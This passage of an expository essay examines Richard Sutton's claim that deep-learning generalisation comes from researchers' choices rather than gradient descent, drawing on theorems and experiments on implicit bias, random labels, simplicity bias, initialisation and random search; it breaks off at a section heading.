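# Does generalisation in deep learning come from the learning algorithm or from human design of data and architecture?

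## The claim and what it takes to test it

Generalisation is the effect that training on some cases has on performance on other cases. In deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models and image classifiers, engineers train a neural network, which is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula gives the right outputs on a set of examples. The network often also gives the right outputs on examples it was not trained on, and researchers still disagree about why. Some look for the cause in the learning algorithm, which is the rule that adjusts the numbers, and others in the work of the people who designed the network, gathered the examples and discarded the versions that failed.

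Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, credits researchers with the generalisation in current models. He won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (26 September 2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether this generalisation was the result of something sculpted. "Humans did it," Sutton answered. "The researchers did it." He added that gradient descent, the field's standard learning algorithm, "will not make you generalize well".

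That answer combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that when many solutions fit the training problems, nothing in gradient descent favours those that will also work on new data. Another is the historical claim that when a system generalises badly, people, in Sutton's words, "fiddle with it until they find a way" that generalises well. He also said that the field has very few automated techniques for promoting transfer (improvement in one situation that results from training in another) and that modern deep learning uses none of them. As evidence he cited catastrophic interference, in which training a network on something new destroys its earlier abilities.

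Interference counts as evidence because Sutton defines generalisation broadly, as any influence of training in one state on behaviour in other states. Generalisation in this sense always happens, and it can be good or bad. Most people in the field use the word only for good influence, so they say that a network either generalises or fails to. Under Sutton's definition, a network that forgets French while learning German has still generalised, but in a bad way.

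Sutton also made an exemption for problems that have only one solution. When Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that nobody really knows what such a model has already taken in, and that there may be only one solution that gets all the problems right. In his view, a system generalises when "it could be this way, it could be that way" and it does it the good way, so finding the only solution does not count. Patel then argued that models were getting better at choosing clean designs in programming, where many designs meet the same specification. Sutton restated his claim. A critic who points to a success must therefore also show that the network could have fitted its training data and still failed.

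Sutton thinks good generalisation is achievable but objects that people bring it about by hand. This fits his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, on why built-in human knowledge loses to methods that scale with computation. The abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, states that "We need to meta-learn how to generalize" and proposes giving each weight its own step size, which the system tunes by checking its predictions as data arrive. At MIT in May 2026 he said that conventional deep learning can "fail catastrophically" when it has to keep learning, and that remedies were taking shape but were not ready, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). By July he had left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*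 (2026). He sounded more confident in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called forgetting "totally curable". Javed, his co-founder, argued that someone has to decide which machine-generated training data are good, and that at present humans do.

### What gradient descent does

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. The architecture is the form of the network: its layers, the connections between them and the functions each unit applies. Together they fix what output the network gives for any input. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights (the initialisation), works out which small change to every weight would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In symbols, with *w* for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the step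 size:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the change from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Nothing in this formula refers to new data, which is the main intuition behind Sutton's case. But the training procedure may still reach some of the weight settings that fit the training data far more often than others, even though they all have the same loss, because where a descent ends depends on where it began and the path it took. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the training procedure. Calculation and experiment are needed to establish whether it exists and whether it makes good solutions more likely.

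What counts as "good" also depends on the test. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the usual theory assumes training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same unknown source. An in-distribution test follows that assumption. For example, an engineer sets aside some photographs from a collection, trains a network on the rest and scores it on the ones set aside. An out-of-distribution test draws its cases from a different source, such as another camera or another country. A network can do very well on the first kind of test and fail the second. Sutton talks about agents that move from one situation to the next in a changing world, which is closer to the out-of-distribution case.

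### Why a learner needs a preference

Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate learning with a shopper who predicts which mangoes at the Groningen market will be good. A yes-or-no version of their example shows why fitting the data is never enough. Suppose the shopper notes whether a mango is brown, soft and fragrant, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. She has tasted five: the two soft kinds that are not brown, both good, and three hard kinds, all bad. Each of the remaining three kinds, all brown, could be good or bad, so 2³ = 8 different rules for classifying all the kinds agree with everything she has tasted.

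Two of the eight are "Soft mangoes are good" and "Soft mangoes are good unless they are brown." The table lists every way the three untasted kinds could turn out, and how many of the three each rule would get right.

| Brown, hard, fragrant | Brown, soft, unscented | Brown, soft, fragrant | "Soft is good" | "Soft is good unless brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | bad | 1 | 3 |
| bad | bad | good | 2 | 2 |
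| bad | good | bad | 2 | 2 |
| bad | good | good | 3 | 1 |
| good | bad | bad | 0 | 2 |
| good | bad | good | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | good | 2 | 0 |
| | | Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both rules average 50% across the eight possibilities, and so does every other way of guessing. Each untasted kind is good in four of the possibilities and bad in the other four, so any guess about it is right in half of them. A shopper who beats a coin toss on the brown mangoes does so because she favours some rules over others and mangoes happen to fit the rules she favours.

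The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He wrote that a program whose only criterion is consistency with its examples can never classify a case it has not seen. It needs some other basis for choosing, which he called bias and which is now usually called inductive bias. The term means only that the procedure ends at some solutions rather than others.

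Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the point into a theorem about any pair of algorithms, one of a family now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. When two algorithms are scored only on cases outside the training set, and each answer counts as right or wrong, then, loosely speaking, the first beats the second on as many target functions as the second beats the first. By this measure, even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out data, has no advantage over choosing whichever does worst. The result depends on the scoring rule. Wolpert found that with squared error, some algorithms do better than others without any assumption about the target. In the mango example, a shopper who answers "half" for every untasted kind has a squared error of 0.25 each time, while one who commits to yes or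 no averages 0.5.

It is easy to read too much into the theorem, because the 50% comes from giving all eight possibilities equal weight, and nobody thinks fruit works like that. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems are not a reason to assume such a uniform distribution. He takes them to show that performance depends on how well two lists of numbers align, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each target in the world. Multiplying the lists target by target and adding up the results gives the expected score. He also cautions that showing real problems are not uniform does not yet tell anyone which algorithm to use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), object that the theorems treat an algorithm as something that takes in only data, whereas many standard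 algorithms also take in a model, which carries a bias, and one can fairly judge them by how well they do relative to that model.

A network that does well on new cases must have a bias that suits those cases, but the theorem does not establish whether that bias came from gradient descent, the architecture or something else. If Sutton's claim that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well" means that it offers no guarantee across all possible problems, the theorem shows that the claim is true, but equally true of every other method, including the one Sutton proposes. The version worth testing is whether, on the data people actually train on, gradient descent finds good solutions more often than a procedure with no preference among the solutions that fit the data.

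### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory avoided the mango problem by keeping the class of available rules small. If a network can express only a limited range of functions, a good fit to enough training data is unlikely to be a fluke, and training error becomes a fair guide to test error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a limited range of functions could not explain why deep networks generalise.

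They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on it with SGD. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser settings. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next and has no structure designed for images. All the figures below come from runs without regularisation (techniques added to discourage overfitting).

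| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

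With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The networks memorised tens of thousands of random labels, and training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

The low scores on random labels are not evidence against SGD, since no method could have beaten chance there. They show that these networks have the capacity to memorise, so the classical explanation fails. They also support the less controversial half of Sutton's remark, that gradient descent will "solve the problem" it is given, whether or not the problem contains anything to learn.

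The rows with true labels are harder for Sutton to explain. A network with that much capacity could almost certainly have fitted all 50,000 true training labels and still mislabelled most other photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe how to build such a solution for a linear model, by making it fit random labels on the test data as well. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, at the size they used, that is about 122,000 weights, under a tenth of what the small Inception had. Bad solutions were available, but SGD reached one that labelled 85.75% of new photographs correctly. The result could have gone either way, which is Sutton's own condition for calling a success generalisation.

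Regularisers explain only some of the generalisation. When the experimenters added two common ones, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with the full set and 59.80% with none. These are the sort of researchers' choices Sutton had in mind. But the network was still generalising without them, since it picked the right one of 1,000 classes 59.80% of the time, and guessing would give 0.1%.

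*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks that memorise random labels learn properties of the images themselves. This can help or hurt when they later train on new photographs.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

The bias that favoured good solutions over bad ones in those runs could have come from the training procedure (the optimiser, initialisation, batch size and stopping time) or from the architecture. The volume hypothesis is one version of the architectural explanation. It holds that solutions that generalise take up most of the space of weights that fit the training data, so even a random draw from that space would tend to find one. *Deep lifts* (2026) is an attempt to derive guarantees of this kind from the architecture alone.

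The data may also help explain generalisation. Many theorists now say that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why simple solutions generalise, because they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function with success on new cases. Simple solutions work if the data contain simple patterns. Those patterns may come from the world, or partly from how people collect, sort and label the data.

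The fourth factor, selection by researchers, works through the other three. People choose the optimiser, the architecture and the data, and they keep the combinations that do well. A scientist might try several algorithms on some data and keep the one with the best held-out score. Wolpert treats that whole procedure as a learning algorithm too. On that view, the fiddling Sutton describes is a slow outer loop of training with a human in it, and it leaves traces in how many variants people tried and what they used to choose between them.

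The basic way to test the first three is to change one ingredient, hold the others fixed and measure performance on new cases. The random-label experiment changed only the data. The table above also contains a rough test of architecture. On the same true labels, the MLP scored 33 points below Inception despite having slightly more weights. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports a test of the training rule on division modulo 97, with a quarter of the cases used for training. In this setting, networks typically memorise first and generalise much later, a delay called grokking. With architecture, data and optimiser settings fixed, a new update rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out cases at step 5,950, while AdamW, a standard optimiser, needed 29,450 steps. Because both reached 95%, the result is stronger evidence about how soon a network generalises than about whether it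 will.

Holding the rest fixed is hard. In the comparison between Inception and the MLP, the initial step size was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other, so architecture was not quite the only difference. Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that an apparent gap between MLPs and Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, shrank to a 1.11-fold difference in grokking delay under matched settings. Most of what earlier work had attributed to architecture came from the optimiser and regularisation.

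*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a worse case. The experimenters tested whether removing one component from a language model changed the benefit of a particular data treatment. They gave both versions the same random seed, which should have given the weights they shared the same starting values. But the two programs drew their random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 shared blocks of weights started with different values. The estimated change in benefit was −0.69. After the experimenters copied the shared weights across by hand, it was +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

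Even perfect controls would not settle how to divide credit between architecture and data when their effects interact. Suppose a plain network on plain data scores 50%, either a better architecture or better data alone raises the score to 60%, and both together raise it to 90%. The better architecture then adds 10 points if it is introduced first and 30 if it is introduced second. Averaging the two gains is one convention for dividing the credit, but the measurements give no reason to prefer it to others.

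Real networks behave like this. Rupa found that plain MLPs of depth four consistently failed to grok, while networks of depth eight succeeded if they had residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The effect of depth therefore depended on another part of the design. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared random sampling of weights with gradient-based training across training sets of different sizes. With few examples, the solutions that fit the training data differed widely in how well they generalised, and the optimiser's bias was essential. With more examples, the architecture contributed more to generalisation, so the division of credit between algorithm and architecture depended on the amount of data.

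## Working out which solution gradient descent picks

Taken literally, Sutton's remark means that gradient descent has no tendency to end at one solution that fits the training data rather than another. For a small model, we can check this with pencil and paper by following the updates from the starting weights to see which solution they reach when the training error is zero.

### One equation, two weights

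Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example, because any pair with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 does, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). These pairs give different predictions for new inputs such as (1, 0), where the prediction is *w*₁.

With half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent is

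$$(w_1, w_2) \leftarrow (w_1, w_2) + \eta \,(5 - w_1 - 2w_2)\,(1, 2)$$

The middle bracket is a single number, the current error, so every update moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From a start at (0, 0), the weights can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2). It is also the shortest fitting solution, with length √5 ≈ 2.24, because the line of fitting solutions is at right angles to (1, 2). The loss has no penalty for long weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that, for a linear model with squared error and a start at zero, gradient descent with very small steps can only converge to the shortest fitting solution.

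The literal claim is therefore false, but the solution gradient descent reaches depends on where training starts. Suppose the weights start at (2, −1). This vector is at right angles to (1, 2), so it contributes nothing to the output, the error is still 5, and no update removes the vector from the weights. Gradient descent adds (1, 2) to it and stops at (3, 1). Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that, in linear regression, gradient descent always ends at the solution closest to the starting weights among those that fit the data.

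The way the model writes its weights matters as well. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a linear model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, *w*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ². It can express exactly the same predictions as before. But the gradient for *u*ᵢ now contains *u*ᵢ as a factor, so small values move slowly and growth compounds. If every *u* and *v* starts at the same value *α*, the weights in the example follow

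$$w_1 = \alpha^2\left(s - \tfrac{1}{s}\right), \qquad w_2 = \alpha^2\left(s^2 - \tfrac{1}{s^2}\right)$$

where *s* starts at 1 and grows until the training example fits. A tiny *α* forces *s* to become large, *s*² is then far bigger than *s*, and the second weight does nearly all the work. The table gives the end points for very small steps.

| Form of the weights | Start | End point | Prediction for (1, 0) |
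|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Plain | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Difference of squares | *α* = 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| Difference of squares | *α* = 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| Difference of squares | *α* = 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |
| Difference of squares | *α* → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any number of weights, if training fits the data. Large starting values lead towards the shortest solution. With starting values closer and closer to zero, the result approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set many weights to zero.

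The algorithm and the data are the same in every row, yet the prediction for (1, 0) ranges from 0 to 3. The right prediction depends on how the inputs affect the true output. If the first input has no effect, 0 is right and a tiny start is the best choice. Woodworth and colleagues worked out that when only *r* of *d* inputs affect the output, the number of examples needed to generalise is proportional to *r* log *d* with a tiny start and to *d* with a large one. With 1,000 inputs of which 5 matter, *r* log *d* is about 35 and *d* is 1,000. If the number of examples falls between the two requirements, both starts fit the training data perfectly but only the tiny one generalises. If all 1,000 inputs mattered a little, a bias towards zeros would have no such advantage.

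### Maximum margin

For the many networks that sort inputs into classes, however, the usual loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so there is no final solution to identify. The direction in which the weights grow matters instead, because doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doesn't change its yes-or-no answers.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. They assumed a linear model, data that some linear boundary through the origin can separate without error, a sufficiently small step size, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the standard logistic loss. The result holds for any initial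 weights.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so an example that the classifier gets right with score *m* contributes to the gradient in proportion to *e*⁻ᵐ. If the example nearest the boundary has a score of 10 and another has a score of 20, the nearer one contributes about 22,000 times as much. In the long run, only the nearest examples affect the direction of the weights, and the weight vector becomes a sum of those examples with positive coefficients, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary. The starting weights stop mattering because the weights keep growing until the initial values are negligible by comparison.

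This convergence is very slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/*t* after *t* steps, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why test performance can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. A method that changes one weight at a time maximises a different kind of margin, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam also change which solution training tends towards.

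Here the theory describes where gradient descent ends up and comes close to explaining why that solution generalises. Vardi points out that older theorems guarantee that classifiers with a large margin perform well on new cases from the same source. Combined with the result of Soudry and colleagues, these theorems give a reason to expect gradient descent to do well, but only where the data permit a large margin, because the algorithm finds the widest available gap between the classes and cannot make it wider.

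### Low rank

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If viewers' tastes follow a few patterns, the true table has low rank, and a method that favours low-rank tables will fill the gaps well.

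One way to fit the known entries is to write the table as a product of two matrices, *W* = *W*₂*W*₁, and run gradient descent on both. This amounts to training a two-layer network without activation functions. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) report that when earlier experimenters did this with small steps and initial values near zero, the completed tables tended to have low rank, though neither the loss nor the size of the matrices required it. Networks with more layers recovered low-rank tables more accurately.

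Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, explain the tendency with a simplified model. They break the table into components, each with a strength *σ* that starts near zero and has to reach a target *σ*\*. In a model with *N* layers, the strength changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sigma^{\,2 - 2/N}\,(\sigma^* - \sigma)$$

With one layer, the first factor equals 1, and all components approach their targets at the same proportional rate. With two layers, that factor is *σ*, so a component grows in proportion to both its current size and its remaining distance from the target. Components with large targets therefore grow faster. If two components start at 0.001 with targets of 12 and 3, the second is still at about 0.01 when the first reaches 6. If the large components alone are enough to fit the known entries, training stops before the small ones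 have grown, and the resulting table has approximately low rank.

Depth strengthens the effect. Suppose two targets differ by 10%, and the larger component has to be 90% learned before the smaller is 10% learned. Gissin and colleagues' bounds then require a starting strength below about one ten-billionth of the smaller target in a two-layer model, but only below about a hundred-thousandth in a four-layer model. Low rank therefore results from the combination of gradient descent, depth and a small starting strength. A one-layer model trained with the same algorithm doesn't show the effect.

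Researchers hoped to sum up such tendencies in a formula, by finding some measure of size (a norm) that gradient descent always makes as small as possible. The shortest solution in the two-weight example has this form. Razin and Cohen found a table with four entries for which no norm works:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Common norms are smallest when the missing entry is 0, and every norm grows without limit if the entry does. Razin and Cohen proved that with very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product matrix (top left times bottom right, minus the product of the other two entries) never changes sign during training. The sign is positive for about half of all random starts, but any table that fits the three known entries has determinant −1. From those starts, training can therefore approach a fit only if the missing entry grows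 towards infinity. When the two 1s are nearly right and the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must be above roughly 100. Every norm grows as a result, while the table gets closer to rank one relative to its size.

Razin and Cohen conclude that low rank describes the bias better than any norm does. The outcome is useless for filling in the table, though, because the estimate eventually passes whatever finite number belongs in the gap. They also cite earlier work that constructed objectives on which variants of gradient descent do not find minimum-norm solutions. This fits what they call the conventional wisdom, that the bias comes from the optimiser and the model together.

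### Why common patterns come first

These theorems cover linear models and their close relatives. For ordinary deep networks, researchers have looked for looser mechanisms. The best known is that networks learn simple functions first, so training can stop before they learn complicated ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which learning a linear classifier could explain a network's early improvement, and more complex functions came later. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a science of training dynamics, reviews work on the order in which networks learn the statistics of the data. Networks trained with SGD first learn differences in the average input of each class, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later the relations among larger groups of inputs. Early in training, language models develop a small subnetwork that predicts each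 word from the one before it.

Another proposed mechanism, known as coherent gradients, is that weight changes which help many training examples are reinforced because the gradient is a sum over examples. Suppose a linear model is trained on 100 examples, all with correct output 1. Each example has one feature shared by all of them and one private feature that no other example has. If all weights start at zero, the gradient for the shared weight is initially 100 times the gradient for any private weight. Gradient descent ends with the shared weight at 100/101, or about 0.99, and each private weight at about 0.01. The model therefore predicts about 0.99 for a new example with the shared feature and an unfamiliar private one. A solution that memorises the training data, with every private weight at 1 and the shared weight at 0, fits that data equally well but predicts 0 for the new example.

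Now suppose half the outputs are 1 and half are −1, assigned at random. The pushes on the shared weight cancel, so each private weight has to reach 1 or −1 on its own, and training takes about 100 times as long. Zhang and colleagues found that real networks took only slightly longer to fit random labels than true ones. So the contrast between shared and private directions is probably much weaker in those networks than in this model.

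A bias towards frequent patterns is easy to confuse with a bias towards simple ones. In the model with 100 examples, gradient descent favours the shared feature because it is frequent, although it is no simpler than the private ones. *Position* suggests that real networks may also be biased towards patterns that occur often in the training data, and that the most frequent patterns may happen to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data. If so, part of what looks like a property of gradient descent is a property of the data. An experimenter could separate the two biases by making a complicated pattern common and a simple one rare, and seeing which the network learns first.

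### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test what a network learns when a simple pattern and a complicated one both fit the data.

Shah and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 pictures, each a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class, the digit was a zero and the photograph showed a car. In the other, the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. The network could learn to tell the classes apart by the digits, which is easy, by the vehicles, which is harder, or by both. To find out which it used, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test pictures, so that a zero might sit on a truck. The network's score fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but was essentially unchanged when they shuffled the photographs, which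 showed that it had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

This passes Sutton's test for a real case of generalisation, since the network could have gone "this way" or "that way". Its choice looks excellent on new pictures made the same way, but would be useless on ordinary photographs of cars and trucks, which have no digit attached. The choice was predictable in both cases, and whether it is good depends on how the experimenters paired digits with vehicles.

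Shah and colleagues also tested networks on synthetic data in which the simplest feature was unreliable. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. A rule based on the simplest feature could be right at most 95% of the time, while a rule based on any one of the more complicated features could be right every time. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature, which lowered their accuracy even on new data from the same source. Two standard remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not fix the problem. Shah and colleagues conjecture that these results extend to natural datasets.

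More data may weaken the bias towards simple rules. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as the search for the shortest total description of a rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and leaves 0.3 bits unexplained per example, while a better rule takes 500 bits and explains everything. The better rule then gives the shorter description once there are more than 1,600 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched from one kind of feature to another in the order this account predicts. The account also implies that extra data can do harm if it leads a network to adopt a complicated feature that is unreliable. If a shortcut is never wrong in training, like the digits in the stacked pictures, more data of the same kind does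 not favour a different rule.

### Starts from which SGD does badly

In the two-weight example, training never removed the effect of starting at (2, −1). In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested whether the starting weights also have a lasting effect in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, using plain SGD with a low step size and batches of 128. They varied only the scale of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten runs at each setting.

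The networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training data at every scale, but their average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. So SGD does reach poor solutions on real photographs with true labels, and they can't be told apart from good ones by their training scores.

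With a standard, well-tuned recipe, the starting scale no longer mattered, and test accuracy was 94.2%. The recipe used a step size of 0.1, momentum, randomly altered copies of the images and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The two-weight example shows why weight decay can have this effect. Updates from the training data never change the part of the weights that lies along (2, −1), but decay shrinks it. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies that part by 0.9999, and after 50,000 steps less than 1% of it is left. Das and colleagues found that in their networks, too, the fading of the starting weights' influence depends on the accumulated strength of such effects, not on the number of epochs. Large steps, small batches and adaptive optimisers also speed up the fading.

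This experiment is the best support so far for Sutton's view. The rise from 58.6% to 94.2% came from settings that people worked out over years of trial and error, and most of those settings don't change the basic idea of following the gradient. But even the worst start gave 58.6% on a task where guessing gives 10%, with a step size and starting scale that nobody had tuned to do well, so something in the combination of SGD, architecture and data was already producing fairly good solutions. These runs cannot show how much of that was due to SGD, because all of them used gradient-based training.

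### Which results reach realistic networks

Theorists have made the most progress with the maximum-margin theorem. By 2020, they had extended it to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Residual connections and many common activation functions break this rule, and in 2022 Vardi still described non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous. These include the image classifiers VGG and ResNet (the latter without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers) and networks with activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU, which are now common in language models.

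The extended theorem is weaker than the linear one in several ways. It applies only after the training loss has fallen below a threshold. It measures the margin relative to the size of the weights, not the distance from a photograph to the decision boundary, so it doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can end up with boundaries very close to their training examples. It shows only that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, and Vardi explains that a point can satisfy those conditions without being even a local maximum. Cai and colleagues also note that normalisation layers and softmax attention, the mechanism by which Transformers weigh different words in a text, fall outside their definitions, so the theorem does not cover standard language models.

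For regression, where the output is a number, the theory fails for much simpler models. Vardi describes a proof about a single unit with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If gradient descent starting from zero always minimised some function of the weights among the solutions that fit the data, that function would have to be constant everywhere except at zero, so it could not determine which solution gradient descent picks. The length of the solution is still within a factor of two of the shortest possible, so the bias exists, but no exact formula of this kind describes it. Theorists also found that small two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error have no general tendency towards low-rank weight matrices.

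The margin theorems also describe training that goes on forever, and their guarantee in that limit does not depend on the starting point. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the starting point still made a difference of 26.5 percentage points after 300 epochs and about as much after 5,000. Their networks used batch normalisation, so the theorem of Cai and colleagues does not apply. Even for linear classifiers, which the original theorem covers, the number of steps needed to get within a given distance of the maximum-margin direction grows exponentially as that distance shrinks. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier can generalise well long before it gets there. Nobody has a comparable theorem for predicting which solution SGD will reach in deep networks trained for a realistic time.

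## Replacing gradient descent with random search

Even without such a theorem, an experimenter can measure what SGD contributes by replacing it with a procedure that has no preference among the solutions that fit the training data. The simplest one is guess and check:

1. Choose an architecture and a range for the weights, such as −1 to 1.
2. Draw every weight at random from that range.
3. Run the network on the training examples and discard it if it gets any of them wrong.
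4. Repeat until a network gets them all right, then score it on new examples.

Random search draws sets of weights at random and never adjusts them, using the training data only to decide which sets to keep. The sets it keeps are an unbiased sample of all the solutions in the chosen range that fit the data. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) collected 1,000 nearly fitting networks this way because SGD might have favoured some regions of the weight space over others.

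On a task with two equally common classes, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data would average 50% accuracy on new examples if the architecture favoured no function over any other. If they average more, the architecture has a bias that suits the data. If SGD scores higher than they do with the same architecture and data, the training procedure accounts for the difference. The volume hypothesis predicts this difference will be small.

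In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) had already found some evidence of this. They trained one image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two that did not use gradients, and all thirteen versions generalised far better than a linear model. They attributed much of this to the shape of the loss function, which all the methods shared. But the methods all searched for a low loss, so they could also have shared a bias, a possibility that guess and check removes.

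### Why it only works with tiny training sets

A function that labels images by coin toss has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 two-class images right, and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 images. Random networks often do better than that, because many of them compute functions that suit the data, but their chances still shrink exponentially. If *p*ₙ is the chance that a random network fits *n* examples, and *a*ₙ is the average accuracy on new examples of the networks that do, then on average

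$$p_{n+1} = a_n \, p_n$$

because the next training example is itself a new example for the networks that fit the first *n*. At 80% accuracy, each extra image raises the expected number of guesses by a quarter. At 75%, going from 300 images to 600 multiplies it by more than 10³⁷.

The same reasoning explains why finding a network that fits after only a few draws suggests that it will generalise. A network that mislabels 30% of all images has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of labelling 32 random ones correctly. In 1,000 draws, the chance that any network this bad fits all 32 is at most about 1%. In four billion draws, even networks that are right only half the time should fit about once. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a general guarantee of this kind. The number of training examples needed to generalise well grows roughly with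 the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

### A tie caused by large starting weights

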